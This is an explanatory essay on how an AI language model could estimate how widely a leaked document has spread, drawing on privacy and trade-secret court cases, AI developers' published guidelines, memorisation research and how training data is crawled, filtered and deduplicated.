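# How a language model could estimate how widely a leak has spread

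## What does it mean for a leak to be widely spread?

A leak is material that someone makes available without the permission of whoever had the right to withhold it. It may be a company memo, an unreleased film or a patient's file. A leak may reach only a few dozen readers on a forum, or it may appear on front pages across the world. An AI assistant can encounter leaked material when a user pastes it into a conversation or a web search returns it. The assistant may then need to judge whether the material is already widely available.

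"The world already has it" can mean several things. A leaked document may sit on a public server that nobody visits, or millions of people may know that it leaked when hardly any of them have read it. Before asking how a model could estimate spread, it helps to be clear about where the model's information comes from and what it would be estimating.

### Where a model's information comes from

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. To build one, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and converts it into tokens, which an OpenAI brochure on privacy describes as numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The developer then trains the model by running the text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Anything the model can later state without looking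 it up, whether about chemistry or a leaked memo, comes from those weights.

OpenAI says on a help page that the part of its training text taken from the public internet includes only what is freely and openly accessible, such as public forums and blogs. A leak can therefore enter training without anybody choosing it, if someone posted a copy or wrote about it on an open page that the developer collected. OpenAI also says there that the model keeps no copies of the sentences it processes. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, but they generate them from their weights. Because a model has no internal archive recording the dates, addresses and number of copies, it has to estimate how widely a leak has spread rather than look it up.

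Training data collection also stops at a date called the knowledge cutoff. A model with a January cutoff has nothing in its weights about a leak in March. It may have very little about one from the previous December, because people had barely begun to write about it by the cutoff.

Search tools fill some of that gap. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, defines a tool as a program that the assistant can call for a specific task, such as retrieving web pages. The model writes a request, the program runs, and its response is added to the conversation for the model to use, without changing the model's weights. A model with search therefore has both an imprecise impression of the web before the cutoff and the current versions of a handful of pages as evidence about a leak.

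### Availability, findability and reach

"Spread" is the general word for how far a leak has travelled, and it covers three quantities.

Availability is the number of copies a person could obtain now. A copy kept on a private disk doesn't count until its owner shares it, but the owner could do so at any time, so availability can recover quickly.

Findability is how much effort and skill it takes to locate a copy now. A copy that appears in search engine results takes seconds to find, while one on an invitation-only forum may take weeks and require knowing the right people. Findability also depends on who is looking, so a file that a security researcher could find in a few hours may be impossible for nearly everyone else to find.

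Reach is how many people have ever seen the content. Write V(s) for the set of people who look at it on day s. Reach on day t is then the size of the combined set:

R(t) = |V(1) ∪ V(2) ∪ … ∪ V(t)|

This set can gain people each day but never lose them, so reach never falls. The formula also shows why download counters are a poor guide to reach. Someone who downloads the file five times adds five to the counter but only one to reach, and someone who gets it from a friend by email adds one to reach without changing the counter.

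Today's availability is yesterday's plus new copies minus lost ones, so unlike reach, it can fall, even to zero. The two are linked because a new reader needs a copy to read. When copies vanish or become very hard to find, reach stops growing but doesn't fall.

Knowing that a leak happened is different from knowing what the leaked material says. News of a leak spreads much more easily than the documents themselves, so usually far more people know about the leak than know its contents. Parts of the same document can also spread unequally. If a newspaper quotes one sentence from a long memo, millions of people may read that sentence while a few thousand read the rest.

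### One leak over a year

Suppose an engineer at Tarn Cycles, an invented maker of electric bicycles, leaks a twelve-page memo about battery fires to a forum for people who build their own battery packs. Members copy it to other sites. In the second month, a national newspaper runs the story, describing the memo without printing or linking to it. The firm's lawyers then start sending removal notices, and most hosts comply. All the figures below are invented too.

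| Time since the leak | Copies on offer | What it takes to find one | People who have ever read the memo | People who have ever heard of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1 | Membership of one hobby forum | 60 | 60 |
| Week 2 | 35 | A web search for the firm and "battery memo" | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Month 2 | 50 | Almost any web search about the firm | 30,000 | 3 million |
| Month 4 | 3 | The exact file name and some patience | 31,000 | 3.3 million |
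| Month 12 | 1 | An introduction to a closed chat group | 31,200 | 3.5 million |

Whether the memo is widely spread in month twelve depends on the measure. Availability has returned to its day-one level, and findability is arguably worse, but reach is more than five hundred times higher. Even more people know about the leak than have read the memo, so somebody who judged by the newspaper story alone would badly overestimate the number of readers.

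Whether a leak is widely spread also depends on which population is being considered, and a raw count of readers doesn't specify that. The memo's 31,200 readers are a small share of a country's population. But if they include nearly every engineer who designs bicycle batteries, then everyone who could do anything with the memo has probably read it.

### What three courts counted

Judges have faced this problem for decades, because several legal protections depend on how far information has already spread, and they have not all counted the same thing when measuring it.

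*DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* concerned a trade secret in CSS, the scrambling system that the association licensed to protect films on DVD. In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program that undid the scrambling. Andrew Bunner put a copy on his website. The association sued Bunner and many others that December, and in January 2000 won a preliminary injunction against the postings. The California Supreme Court considered a free-speech question and sent the case back to a California appeal court, which reversed the injunction in 2004.

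A trade secret is worth protecting only while the people who could profit from it do not generally know it. The appeal court held that posting a secret online does not automatically make it generally known, because the posting might be "sufficiently obscure or transient" that competitors never learn of it. But hundreds of websites had carried DeCSS by the time the association sued. The association also had no evidence that the information was still secret when Bunner posted his copy.

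The court, then, cared about reach within a particular population, namely competitors and others for whom the information had economic value. Nobody had counted those readers. The judges instead inferred reach from availability, reasoning that so many copies, spreading so fast to such an eager audience, must have reached the relevant people. That inference is sensible when there are hundreds of copies, but it would be much weaker for a single posting on an obscure page.

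The UK Supreme Court decided the privacy case *PJS v News Group Newspapers* in 2016. PJS, a well-known entertainer, had obtained an injunction to stop the *Sun on Sunday* from publishing a story about his sex life. An American magazine then named him, and the name spread across websites and social media. English newspapers could and did report at length that a celebrity had an injunction, but they could not name him. In the terms above, the event was famous while the crucial piece of the content, his identity, was still under restraint.

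The Court of Appeal concluded that the injunction had become pointless and lifted it, but the Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger noted claims that between 20% and 25% of the population knew who PJS was, which left at least 75% who did not. The majority took the story's reach into account but did not decide the case on that alone. A claim based purely on secrecy might well have failed by then, but in the majority's view privacy also protects people against intrusion. They thought intense coverage in the English press would add greatly to the intrusion and distress that the internet had already caused PJS and his children. Lord Toulson, dissenting, thought the confidentiality so porous that it was an illusion to speak of the story as still secret.

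The two sides mostly agreed on how widely the name had spread. Anyone determined to learn it could. They disagreed about whether this made the remaining restraint worthless, and a better estimate of the leak's reach would not have settled that.

The best-known phrase for low findability comes from the third case, which did not involve a leak. In *US Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a television correspondent and a press-freedom group used the Freedom of Information Act to request Charles Medico's FBI "rap sheet", a summary of any arrests, charges and convictions. The FBI held such sheets on more than 24 million people. Much of the information in a rap sheet is already on public record in a courthouse or police station somewhere, and the requesters argued that Medico could have little privacy interest in it.

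The US Supreme Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between scattered records that a diligent searcher might find around the country and a computerised summary in one place. The scattered records had what the Court called "practical obscurity". They were available to the public, but the Court gave weight to the labour of finding and assembling them. It added that privacy at common law had depended partly on how far a fact had spread and partly on the passage of time, which can make a once-public fact private again. Findability can account for this because it can fall, unlike reach as defined above.

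These ways of counting give different results for the Tarn memo in month twelve. If nearly every battery engineer has read it, then on the *Bunner* measure the secret is gone, and removing copies won't restore it. On the *Reporters Committee* measure, a single copy in a closed chat group is about as obscure as a document can be.

### Why a model would need the estimate

AI developers' guidance for their models also covers spread, though seldom under that name. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, lists eight considerations that affect how much weight to give a potential harm. They include the harm's probability, its severity and how many people it affects. Another is "counterfactual impact", the difference the model's actions make compared with what would have happened anyway. Anthropic's example is a request that involves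 freely available information.

The plainest reason for a model to estimate spread is that repeating a document's contents changes little if anyone can find it in seconds, but may change a lot if only one copy survives in a closed group. On this reasoning, the relevant measures are availability and findability for the person asking, at the time they ask, and past reach doesn't matter. For example, by month twelve the Tarn memo has reached 31,200 readers, but it is not freely available in any ordinary sense.

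However, Anthropic does not treat availability as decisive. In one example, 1,000 users ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. The information is easy to find online and useful for safety, so Anthropic thinks it is probably fine to explain which chemicals to keep apart. It says the model should be more hesitant to give detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases, even if the user could get the instructions elsewhere. Although the example is about hazards rather than leaks, it shows that an estimate of availability is one input among several, with no fixed weight. Anthropic separately lists individual privacy and the rule of law among the values that the model has to balance.

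OpenAI's rule on personal information gives availability even less weight. *OpenAI Reveals Internal Rules for ChatGPT* (Virtualization Review, 2024) quotes the May 2024 first draft of the Model Spec, which told the assistant not to give out anyone's private or sensitive details on request, "even if the information is available somewhere online", and added that what counts as private depends partly on context. The October 2025 version repeats the quoted sentence and includes an example in which a user asks for the home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details of everyone at a company. OpenAI approves of an answer that leaves these out, and says this holds even if the data have leaked online.

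Information is "somewhere online" if even a single copy exists there, however hard it is to find. Under this rule, such a copy doesn't make the information allowed. But an estimate of spread still matters for public figures, because the 2025 version allows information about them that is "generally public" and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure. That includes a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal number. To apply the test to a less obvious fact, a model needs some idea of how public the fact is.

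OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice. One difference is that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its non-overridable rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the official list of changes, which includes a new section on handling context and memory with respect for privacy. The summary mentions no change to the rule about information already online, so the 2024 principle probably still stands, though a summary can miss a rewording.

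The new material on context concerns a different kind of spread, that of a user's private information. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has told ChatGPT about a pregnancy and later asks for help with a message to colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should mention dietary restrictions and leave out the pregnancy. The model has good reason to assume that very few people know about the pregnancy, because the user confided it in an earlier conversation.

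Under OpenAI's guidelines, a model hardly needs to estimate how widely a leak has spread when a user supplies the text and asks for a translation or summary. The 2024 draft told the assistant never to refuse such requests. The 2025 version narrows this to "limited requests" and explains that transforming content a user already has adds little to their capacity for harm. By this reasoning, it only matters whether that user has the content, which the model can confirm from the conversation. The exception does not allow the model to use a title or web address from the user to fetch restricted content the user hasn't supplied.

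Outside that situation, the model has little evidence of how widely a leak has spread. OpenAI notes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant can rely only on what is observable in the current interaction, and that it rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer afterwards. A model with the Tarn memo in its conversation has one copy and can't tell from it how many others exist, if any. Without a search tool, its only other evidence is whatever it learned in training.

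## What does a model's recall say about how often it saw something?

Suppose a user mentions the Tarn memo and the assistant can describe the battery fires, though nobody has pasted in the text and it has run no search. The assistant is using recall, which is whatever a model can state or reproduce without looking anything up. Models learn best what appears most often in their training text, so a leak that a model knows well has presumably appeared there many times. The leak's exposure is how often it appears in that text. Exposure may not match how widely the leak has spread in the world, because developers filter their text and remove repeated copies before training.

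Even inferring exposure from recall is less reliable than it looks. Repetition improves recall, but so do several other factors, and a model that can recall a leak usually can't identify which of them was responsible.

### How repetition builds recall

During training, one sentence about Tarn's batteries shifts a model's weights very little, and the billions of sentences that follow shift them again in other directions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each encounter with a fact raised its probability slightly, but the gain faded unless the model encountered the fact again.

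In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition in the training text affects word-for-word recall. They gave GPT-Neo models the opening of passages from their training text and checked whether the models produced the next 50 tokens (about 25 words) exactly. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages completed by roughly the same number of percentage points. The models rarely completed passages with only a few copies. As a control, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so easily guessed passages explain only a small part of the result.

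Recall also depended on the length of the prompt. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the passages after a 50-token opening and 65% after a 450-token one, although its exposure to the passages had not changed.

Heavily copied passages might also differ from rare ones in other ways that affect recall. To address this, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training text, choosing at random which ones appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. More copies produced stronger recall, but the same number of copies produced weaker recall when the training text was 500 billion tokens long than when it was 100 billion. When every copy came in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer recalled them. When every copy came in the last quarter, it recalled more than if the copies had been spread throughout.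 So recall seems to track roughly the copies' share of the training text, weighted towards the end of training, and only loosely the number of copies.

Models also memorise structurally simple passages more readily than complex ones when there are few copies, according to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025). A model may therefore memorise a leaked form letter from fewer copies than a dense technical memo.

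### Why larger models need fewer repetitions

In the GPT-Neo experiments, a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of reproduced passages by 19 percentage points. A later literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025) also reports that larger models consistently memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions.

*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Training exposes a model to far more facts than it has independent internal directions to store them in, so the stored facts overlap. Retrieving one also retrieves a little of many others, which acts as noise. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, while a bigger model has more room and therefore less noise. The model recalls the fact correctly once its signal clearly exceeds the noise. The paper uses this account to motivate its formula but doesn't claim to derive the formula from it.

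To test the idea, they asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked automatically whether each reference was real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the following curve fitted the scores best:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable weights) in billions. S is the number of scholarly papers on the topic, used as a proxy for exposure. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and it gives 0.5 when the expression in brackets is zero. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 0.5 on a topic with roughly 220,000 papers, while one with 405 billion reaches it with about 800. The same score can therefore correspond to exposures that differ by a factor of more than two hundred.

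Those figures are only illustrative. The curve explains about 60% of the variation in scores, and models of equal size but different training differed by up to 0.23. The number of papers on a topic is also a crude proxy, since new papers mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones. A simpler comparison still supports the same conclusion. Among the references that models recalled correctly, the median paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B, so a paper's appearance in the bigger model's answers is weaker evidence that the paper is famous.

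Model size matters much less for very common facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models on the same Wikipedia text and counted how often each fact appeared in it. On facts with about a thousand mentions or more, the models scored between 79% and 89%, and the larger ones had no clear advantage. On rarer facts they scored between 26% and 33%, and within each type of model the larger version did better. Once a fact is common enough for nearly every model to recall it, you can't tell from a correct answer whether it was mentioned a few thousand times or a few million.

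Correcting for size would not be enough even if a model knew its own size, which developers of closed models generally don't disclose. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorisation varies greatly between model families, and that a more capable model doesn't necessarily memorise more. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lies in passages that a model has at least a 50% chance of continuing word for word. The share was 43% for Llama 3.1 70B, 4.4% for Llama 1 65B and 0.08% for Pythia 12B. All three had trained on a collection that contained the book. The two Llama models are nearly the same size, so neither size nor a change in the book's fame explains the tenfold difference between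 them.

### Names missing from novels

*Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to connect recall with copies on the web. The researchers wanted to know which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had learned from, since OpenAI had not said. They collected 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020 and drew 100 short passages from each, all containing one personal name and no other names. They masked the name and asked the model to fill it in.

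The passages contain almost no clues to the missing name. One of the researchers scored 0% without looking anything up, and answering "Mary" every time would score 0.6%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first *Harry Potter* book. It did far worse on most modern fiction, averaging about 3% on bestsellers.

For each book, the team then took ten strings of ten words and counted exact matches on Google, on Bing and in two public collections of training text, C4 and the Pile. They compared the results using rank correlation (Spearman's ρ), which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

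| Agreement between GPT-4's accuracy and the number of matches (ρ) | Google | Bing | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books published before 1928 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Later books | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

GPT-4's accuracy on the older books, which anyone may copy, ranks them fairly well by how often their text appears online. The ranking is much looser for later books, mostly still in copyright, which Chang and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller number of copies. Recall is therefore likely to be a weaker guide for leaks, because a leaked document is more like a copyrighted novel than like *Alice*, in that its owner objects to copies and there are usually few of them. Even near the top of the list, the order can be wrong. Google returned more matches on average for *Harry Potter* than for *Alice* (3,074 against 2,590), yet GPT-4 was more accurate on *Alice*.

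The researchers suspected that a book's popularity drives both its number of web copies and the model's recall of it, since people quote, reprint and shelve a popular book in many places at once. They did not claim that the copies cause the recall. Popularity and the number of copies tend to rise together for books, but a leak can be discussed across a whole country while lawyers remove the copies.

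Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, list this test among those whose targets are too short to separate memory from good guessing. They want researchers to run every such test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. When they did so with Wikipedia articles, a 32-billion-parameter model completed ten-token endings from unseen articles about 24% as often as endings from its training articles. The criticism is fair, but it barely affects the high scores in *Speak, Memory*, because guessing alone could not recover 98% of the missing names in *Alice*. It matters much more for books that score 2% or 3%, as most modern fiction does.

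### Facts and headlines

When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a fact appears in it instead of estimating this with a search engine. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo-7B in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested the model on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in twelve languages, and counted the documents that contained both halves of each fact. The logarithm of that count correlated with the probability of a correct answer at r = 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

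That relationship is very strong, but it concerns probabilities, and a single answer is either right or wrong. With the best possible cut-off for each language, predictions of individual answers from frequency alone were correct 82% of the time in English and only 60% in Spanish. Some of the misses were facts that rarely appear in one language but that the model had learned from English. Similarly, a model might answer a question in Catalan about a leak that only the English-language press had covered.

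The link between frequency and recall is weaker for news headlines, which resemble leaks more than capital cities do. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) further trained Llama 3 8B on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei to generate the title of the article a reader opens next. The model reproduced titles more faithfully when they appeared more often in those sessions, but the correlation was only 0.30 for exact matches and 0.33 for approximate ones, which means frequency accounted for about a tenth of the variation. These figures probably understate how well the model remembered the titles, because it also lost marks for producing a real headline other than the expected one.

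Ishihara's model also produced a slightly garbled version of one popular headline 25,840 times, including in response to unrelated prompts. If the same happens with leaks, a question about an obscure leak could prompt the model to produce details of a famous one. The model would then appear to recall the obscure leak even if it was never in the training data.

### Estimating frequency from inside a model

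In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a trained model's internal workings to estimate how often a term had appeared in the model's training text.

They started from facts with three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". When a model processes the words "Miles Davis plays the", it turns them into long lists of numbers, or vectors, and transforms these layer by layer. Call the vector for "Miles Davis" at a middle layer **s**, and the final vector from which the model picks its next word **o**. A great deal of complicated computation lies between the two. For some relations, however, a very simple formula comes close to the same result:

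**o** ≈ W**s** + b

Here W is a fixed table of numbers that multiplies the subject's vector, and b is a fixed vector added to the result. Surprisingly, the same W and b work for the whole relation. Given the vector for Cat Stevens instead, the formula gives "guitar". When this works, the model has a linear representation of the relation.

The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples per relation by calculating how small changes in **s** would change **o** and averaging the results. They checked the formula with two measures. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same word as the full model. Causality is how often editing a subject's vector with the formula makes the model give a different chosen answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

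Next they counted how often the subjects and objects of about two dozen relations occurred together in the training text. Causality rose with the average count (r = 0.82). It was consistently above 0.9, which they treat as nearly perfect, once a relation's pairs had co-occurred on average about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The smallest model needed the most repetition, as one would expect, but three models are too few to establish a rule. In the OLMo models, whose training the team could follow as it progressed, it made no difference how early the pairs reached the threshold.

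Finally, the team used the relationship in reverse. They fitted a regression, a statistical procedure that learns to predict one quantity from others, to estimate the frequency of a term such as "The Beatles" from faithfulness, causality, the model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. On relations not used in the fitting, the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time.

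When the regression used only accuracy and answer probabilities, which are roughly what anyone can get by quizzing a model from outside, it barely beat the baseline of always guessing an average frequency. The useful signal came from measurements inside the network, which an assistant can't make in the middle of a conversation. Even with those measurements, the regression did little better than the baseline at predicting how often two terms appear together. Estimating a leak's spread requires that kind of prediction. Tarn Cycles may appear in thousands of product reviews, but what matters is how often its name appears alongside the memo.

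Some of the regression's errors were very large. The team fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, whose training text mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times. The regression predicted 131 mentions (207 times too low) based on the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother, and 5,826 (4.6 times too low) based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother.

A correct answer is poor proof that a fact was common in the training text, because a model can also recall facts it rarely saw. In the same data, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in OLMo-7B's entire training text, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time. Each prompt began with five worked examples that showed what kind of answer to give. The model might well have done worse without them, but examples about other stars don't contain the answer.

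### A rough ranking without a count

The correlation is 0.93 for simple facts but about 0.3 for headlines, and a regression gets almost nothing out of a model's answers. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers averaged over. The 0.93 describes a single model's chance of recalling simple facts of a given frequency. Each book's score rests on 100 questions, so lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out. The headline study scored one title at a time. Merullo and colleagues attempted the hardest task, predicting an actual frequency for relations that their regression had not been fitted on.

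So recall can roughly rank similar items by how often one model saw them, if there are enough questions about each, but it doesn't show how many times the model saw any of them. One right answer about the Tarn memo isn't enough to rank it. The best approach would be to ask many questions about the memo, ask as many about other leaked memos of known exposure, and see where it ranks among them.

A failure to recall is weaker evidence still, because the wording of the question can be enough to cause one. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same person under different names. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, switching names changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of pairs.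 Leaks often go by several names, and a model may recall a document when asked about "the Tarn battery memo" but not when asked about its official title.

A chat assistant can also fail to reproduce text that it has memorized. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, one with only its initial training and one trained further to follow instructions in a chat. The first reproduced typical passages of *Alice* perfectly, while the second reproduced almost nothing from any of the nine books tested. A little extra training on other books let the chat version reproduce most of *Alice*, so the text had been in its weights all along. After that extra training, its recall across 32 books correlated at 0.5 with their number of Goodreads ratings, so the link between recall and popularity had survived too, though ordinary users of the chat version wouldn't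 see it.

### Recalling the leak and recalling the document

In models too, knowing of a leak is separate from knowing its contents, because the two come from different kinds of exposure. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of the same biographies instead of identical copies. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better at supplying personal details from a name alone, whereas training on exact copies had built memory for the wording. News coverage resembles the paraphrases, because dozens of reporters describe one event in their own words, while mirror sites reproduce the leaked text exactly, like the identical copies.

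If the assistant can say that a memo about battery fires leaked from Tarn Cycles, its training text probably contained reports of the leak, but this is little evidence of whether it contained the memo itself. The event's fame also shouldn't do much to improve recall of the memo's text. When Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often, their smaller model recalled both about equally well, and the larger one recalled those from popular books only slightly better.

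Word-for-word recall of the memo would be better evidence that copies of it were in the training text, provided the passage is long and distinctive rather than a single famous line. In the 2025 experiments on books, Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It still reproduced a few passages from one such book, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. If a newspaper had printed one sentence of the Tarn memo, a model could recite that sentence without having been trained on the other twelve pages.

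The test is also awkward to run in a conversation. If the user has pasted in the memo, the model can repeat it whether or not it was in the training text. Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a chat model to repeat passages back and found that it did so equally well whether or not it had trained on them. The user would instead have to paste in only the first half of the memo and let the model continue. Even a fluent continuation proves nothing until someone compares it with the real second half, which the model doesn't have.

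If the continuation matches the memo line for line, the memo was almost certainly in the training text, but perhaps not very often. An 8-billion-parameter model trained by Wei and colleagues could fill in a missing detail of a biography almost perfectly, when the prompt supplied the rest, after seeing just 16 copies in 100 billion tokens. Commercial models learn from far more text, which dilutes each copy, but many are also far larger, which makes recall easier. The Tarn memo had 35 copies online in its second week, when only 4,000 people had read it.

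## Does frequency in training data match spread in the world?

Recall gives at best a rough idea of how often a model saw something in training. To judge how widely a leak has spread, the model must also infer how many copies exist in the world from how many were in its training text. This is hard because developers discard most of the web when they prepare training data and repeat some of what they keep.

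The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full account of how it selected training data for Olmo 3, a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. It started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on text from 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Commercial developers publish far less and may select their data differently.

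### What a crawler can reach

Olmo 3's web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Its crawler, CCBot, saves the pages it can fetch. A leak that circulates only in closed chat groups therefore adds nothing to the archive, however many people read it. On the open web, a leak with more copies has more chances of being collected, so at this first step, more web copies generally mean more training copies.

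When websites block AI crawlers, the link between how often something appears in training data and how widely it has spread gets weaker. A website can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five Central European countries in October 2026. Between 0.70% and 3.82% of sites opted out of AI training, depending on the country. In a random sample of Slovak sites, those missing from Common Crawl's lists were about eight times as likely to block its crawler, CCBot, as those on them, so the blocks seem to keep sites out of the archive.

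Random blocking of a few per cent would hardly matter, but popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the world's 10,000 most popular sites. Of the 6,368 with a readable robots.txt in November 2026, 17.8% blocked CCBot and 16.8% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

Large news publishers block AI crawlers far more often. ECO's *Proibido treinar, permitido citar* (2026) reports that of 70 studied by the consultancy FT Strategies, 68.6% block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, while none fully blocks Google's search crawler. So a story can be easy to find on Google but absent from Common Crawl. How much coverage of a leak enters training data also depends on which outlets report it. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in January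 2026 the BBC and the *New York Times* blocked every AI crawler checked in one analysis, while Fox News and *The Independent* allowed them all. Smaller outlets tend to allow AI crawlers. Daily Maverick's *'Extraction without compensation'* (2026) reports that only 30.4% of 263 South African news sites block any.

Because many news sites block AI crawlers, a leak that the major papers reported could appear on fewer pages in a crawl than a rumour that only fringe sites repeated. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

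However, bots can ignore robots.txt. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* cites an estimate by the analytics firm TollBit that 30% of AI bots' page fetches in late 2025 did so, though that figure includes fetches for live answers as well as for training. Some publishers also admit bots from companies that pay them. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots by default* (Deck, 2026) reports that Dow Jones now disallows bots by default on the *Journal*'s site but admits three of OpenAI's. OpenAI's models could therefore learn about a leak from the *Journal* when a competitor's models could not.

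### What the filters remove

Ettinger and colleagues next removed 84.6% of the documents they had collected. Their filters dropped spam and adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too many symbols or too much internal repetition, and anything not in English. Copies of a text usually pass or fail these filters together because they share its language and layout. The filters remove a leaked memo in French however many copies exist, and they may remove a leaked table of passwords for having too many symbols.

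Filtering thresholds also vary between developers. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) loosened the usual rules to preserve technical writing and kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, compared with the 12.7 billion that the usual rules would have kept. The same leaked page could easily be included in one model's training text but not another's.

Leaked personal records would fail one of Olmo 3's filters, however widely they had spread. The team used the filter on a separate collection of academic PDFs, to remove sensitive personal information without losing every paper that names its authors. It tests whether a type of document is "intended for public dissemination", so a conference paper with names and employers in it passes, but a bank statement with the same details does not. The filter removed only 4.9% of the PDFs, though, and the team did not apply it to ordinary web pages.

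### How deduplication erases the count

Deduplication, the removal of identical and near-identical texts, weakens the link between frequency in training data and spread in the world the most. It cut Olmo 3's web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion in three stages.

The first stage computed a short fingerprint of each document's text. Identical texts have identical fingerprints, so the program kept one copy and deleted the others. This stage left 12.8 billion documents.

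The second stage looked for near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, and left 9.8 billion. The standard method is to break each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and ask how much two sets of sequences, A and B, have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Nobody can compare billions of documents pair by pair, so a technique called MinHash condenses each set into a short list of numbers, built so that any given number matches between two documents with probability J. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight and treated two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. The chance of that is

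1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 92% when J is 0.8 and about 0.1% when J is 0.3. With these settings, a mirror with a new header is almost certain to go. Two reporters' accounts of the same leak, which may share little beyond a few quotations, will almost certainly both stay.

Olmo 3's third deduplication stage searched documents for passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) that occurred more than once and removed most of the repeats. If thirty newspapers had printed the same long paragraph of a leaked memo, many of the articles would lose that paragraph but keep the reporters' own words.

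Ettinger and colleagues describe duplicate counts as a weak sign of quality, since people tend to copy better documents more, and they acknowledge that their method "necessarily discards the quality signal". They accepted this loss because they wanted to decide for themselves which texts to repeat. The loss is more serious for estimating a leak's spread, because the number of copies is the closest thing in a crawl to a measure of availability, and it is removed before the model is trained.

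Penedo and colleagues tried deduplicating across all 96 of their crawls at once. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, and the text it kept had more adverts and keyword lists than the text it removed. So they deduplicated each crawl separately instead. A page that stays online for years can therefore appear in the dataset many times, while a page that lawyers have removed within weeks appears at most once. In a dataset like this, frequency depends more on how long a text stayed up than on how many sites carried it.

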